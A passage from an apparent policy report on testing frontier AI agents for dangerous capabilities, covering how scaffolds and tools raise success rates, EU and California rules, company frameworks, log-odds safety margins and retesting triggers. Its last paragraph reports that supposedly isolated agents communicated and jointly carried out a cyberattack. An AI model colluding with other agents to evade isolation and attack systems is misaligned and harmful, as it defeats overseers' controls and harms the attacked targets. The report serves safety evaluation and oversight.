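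−0.85 + 0.93 = 0.08

which is a success rate of about 52 percent. One scaffold in twenty would do at least that well.

The model's share of the variance does not enter this calculation, so an even larger share would be no more reassuring.

An evaluator may also be using a below-average scaffold without knowing it. If the 30 percent success rate was measured with a scaffold one standard deviation below average, the model would succeed about 66 percent of the time with a scaffold at the 95th percentile.

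These figures come mostly from ordinary computer tasks, such as compiling software, although the benchmark includes some cryptanalysis. They may not apply to dangerous tasks. Scaffolds may matter more in a long attack, where an agent has to keep track of many steps, and less in one that requires knowledge the model lacks.

The data also don't prove that switching scaffolds would cause the gain. Bulut warns that none of the estimated effects is causal, and Hardy and colleagues give the same warning about their own analysis of agent leaderboards. The 52 percent is somewhat too high because part of the variation between scaffolds is noise. But public leaderboards contain few scaffolds built by skilled attackers for one purpose, so the true upper end could be higher.

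### What the European rules require

According to the European Commission, the EU Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems", so the unit of assessment is formally the model. But the European Commission's definition of a model includes "versions with access to different tools". The Commission also lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. An agent can therefore affect the assessment, even though the rules don't treat it as a separate unit.

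Developers have to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by adapting scaffolds, tools and computing budgets. Their tests must at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model and how customers are expected to use it, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". This is a demanding standard. In a separate part of the Code, on protecting models from theft, the typical non-government attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That amount would pay for more than 5,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest cyber range.

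The Code requires developers to define risk tiers by model capabilities and to add a safety margin for later improvements and for capabilities that testing failed to bring out. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify a number.

Developers must update their safety report when they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include "access to additional tools" and a larger computing budget. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. Developers of the most capable models must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

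The main gap concerns tools that other companies add. The safety chapter is a set of commitments by model developers, who have to match another company's scaffold or tools in their tests only if they know about them. A small firm could connect an advanced model to unusual software without the model's developer finding out. The European Commission recognises in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that scaffolding can create systemic risk even in models below the state of the art.

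### What California and the companies require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the unit of assessment is again the model. It is mainly a disclosure law and lets developers choose which scaffolds and tools to use in testing.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework includes safety margins and allows OpenAI to treat a model as having crossed a threshold even without direct evidence that it has. For models covered by EU law, it gives examples of changes that would lead to a new safety report, including further training and riskier integration into OpenAI's own systems. Unlike the EU list, these examples do not include additional tools or larger computing budgets.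 The examples are not exhaustive, but a more explicit commitment would be easier for outsiders to check.

The older *Preparedness Framework* gives more detail on elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing "with the best presently-available scaffolds" and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. The company treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If it plans to publish a model's weights (its parameters), evaluators should also try fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do the same.

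OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and also to "any agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. Some of the thresholds also include tools. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the Critical cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach the Critical threshold by completing the full production of a biological threat once it has the necessary tools and equipment. A test without tools could not show that a model had met either condition.

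OpenAI's practice has also varied. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a browser, a terminal and connections to outside data. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats that launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, so the assessment covered the model and its tools together. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assigns the Critical rating to the model but explains that the model can find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access".

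Later in September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI documented dots in an appendix to Astra's system card. An appendix makes sense if the model's assessment already covered equally powerful tools, but users can connect dots to different apps, so one assessment can't cover every combination in detail.

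Anthropic and Google DeepMind also assess models with additions such as scaffolding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as current. Anthropic's policy took account of the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. It also called for a new assessment once six months of progress in these methods had accumulated, even if the model had not changed. Google DeepMind sought to equip models with scaffolding so that its tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build on those models.

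The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the companies' practice with the EU Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in cyber tests and several attempts per question in some tests of biological and other weapons risks. These methods test how much extra tokens and attempts help, but not what new tools would add.

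### How large should a safety margin be?

Adding a margin to the measured score is the simplest protection, because it needs no further tests. The margin should be set in log-odds, not in percentage points. Adding the 0.93 log-odds from the Terminal-Bench calculation would raise a success rate of 5 percent to 12, 30 percent to 52, and 90 percent to 96. A flat margin of 22 points, which matches the increase at 30 percent, would raise 5 percent to 27.

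If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and a developer accepts a 5 percent risk that the model will exceed it in a given scaffold, the model can score at most 28 percent in an average scaffold. With the 2 percent risk from the cost example, the limit is 24 percent.

Such a margin covers only ordinary differences between scaffolds. The rise from 5 to 30 percent in AISI's token-budget example is a gain of 2.1 log-odds, more than twice the margin. A margin is also useless if an agent scored zero because it lacked access to something the task required. Evaluators can't tell from that score what the agent would do with access, so they have to supply the missing tool and test again.

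### Two scaffolds for every model

Evaluators could run each model in a fixed reference scaffold to compare models over time, and again in the best scaffold they can build to better estimate what an attacker could achieve. Bulut recommends a reference scaffold for leaderboards, but advises users to test a model in the scaffold they will use.

Measuring the gap between the two results would also be useful, because a margin based on older models would be too small if the gap were larger for newer ones. The gap might grow if newer models gained more from large budgets.

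Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best result slightly exaggerates a model's ability. If nine scaffolds each have a true success rate of 30 percent and attempt 100 tasks, the best will score about 37 percent on average through luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one half of the tasks and measuring it on the other. In a danger test, the exaggeration makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than the opposite error.

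Best-effort testing still depends on the evaluators' skill and budget. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas attackers can keep improving a scaffold for as long as the model is available.

### Testing combinations of tools

Evaluators can't test every combination of tools, because twenty tools form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. Testing an agent only with all twenty at once could miss a dangerous capability. Models in an earlier experiment did worse with a large pool of tools, so an agent that fails with twenty might succeed with three of them.

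A practical plan would start with tools that provide new kinds of access, such as specialised biology models, laboratory equipment or login details for real networks. Evaluators could test each alongside a shell and a browser, then test selected groups in which every pair of tools appears at least once. A balanced design like the one proposed earlier for six tools would keep the number of runs manageable. It could still miss a danger that appears only when three particular tools are present, so experts in each field should add the combinations that worry them most.

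### When to test again

New tools appear too often to run a full assessment for each one. Stein's survey alone covered more than 177,000 public tools. A better trigger is a change in access, such as a first connection to laboratory equipment or a much larger computing budget. A review every few months would catch gradual improvements in scaffolds, which no single change would reveal.

METR (2025) published an example safety framework that combines light and full evaluations at set trigger points. A light test can help evaluators decide whether a full one is necessary, but a test with few tasks will usually miss small changes. With 50 tasks, evaluators would usually detect a rise in success from 10 to 30 percent but rarely one from 10 to 15 percent.

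Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a tool, limit who has access or monitor use more closely. OpenAI, for example, required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, so the safeguard depended on the combination of model and tools. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can add tools later and nobody can recall the copies. Such a model needs a larger margin below the danger threshold and the most thorough testing with tools before release.

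Even an assessment of one model with all its tools can miss a danger that arises when several agents act together. In August 2026, METR found that large numbers of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and carried out a cyberattack together.
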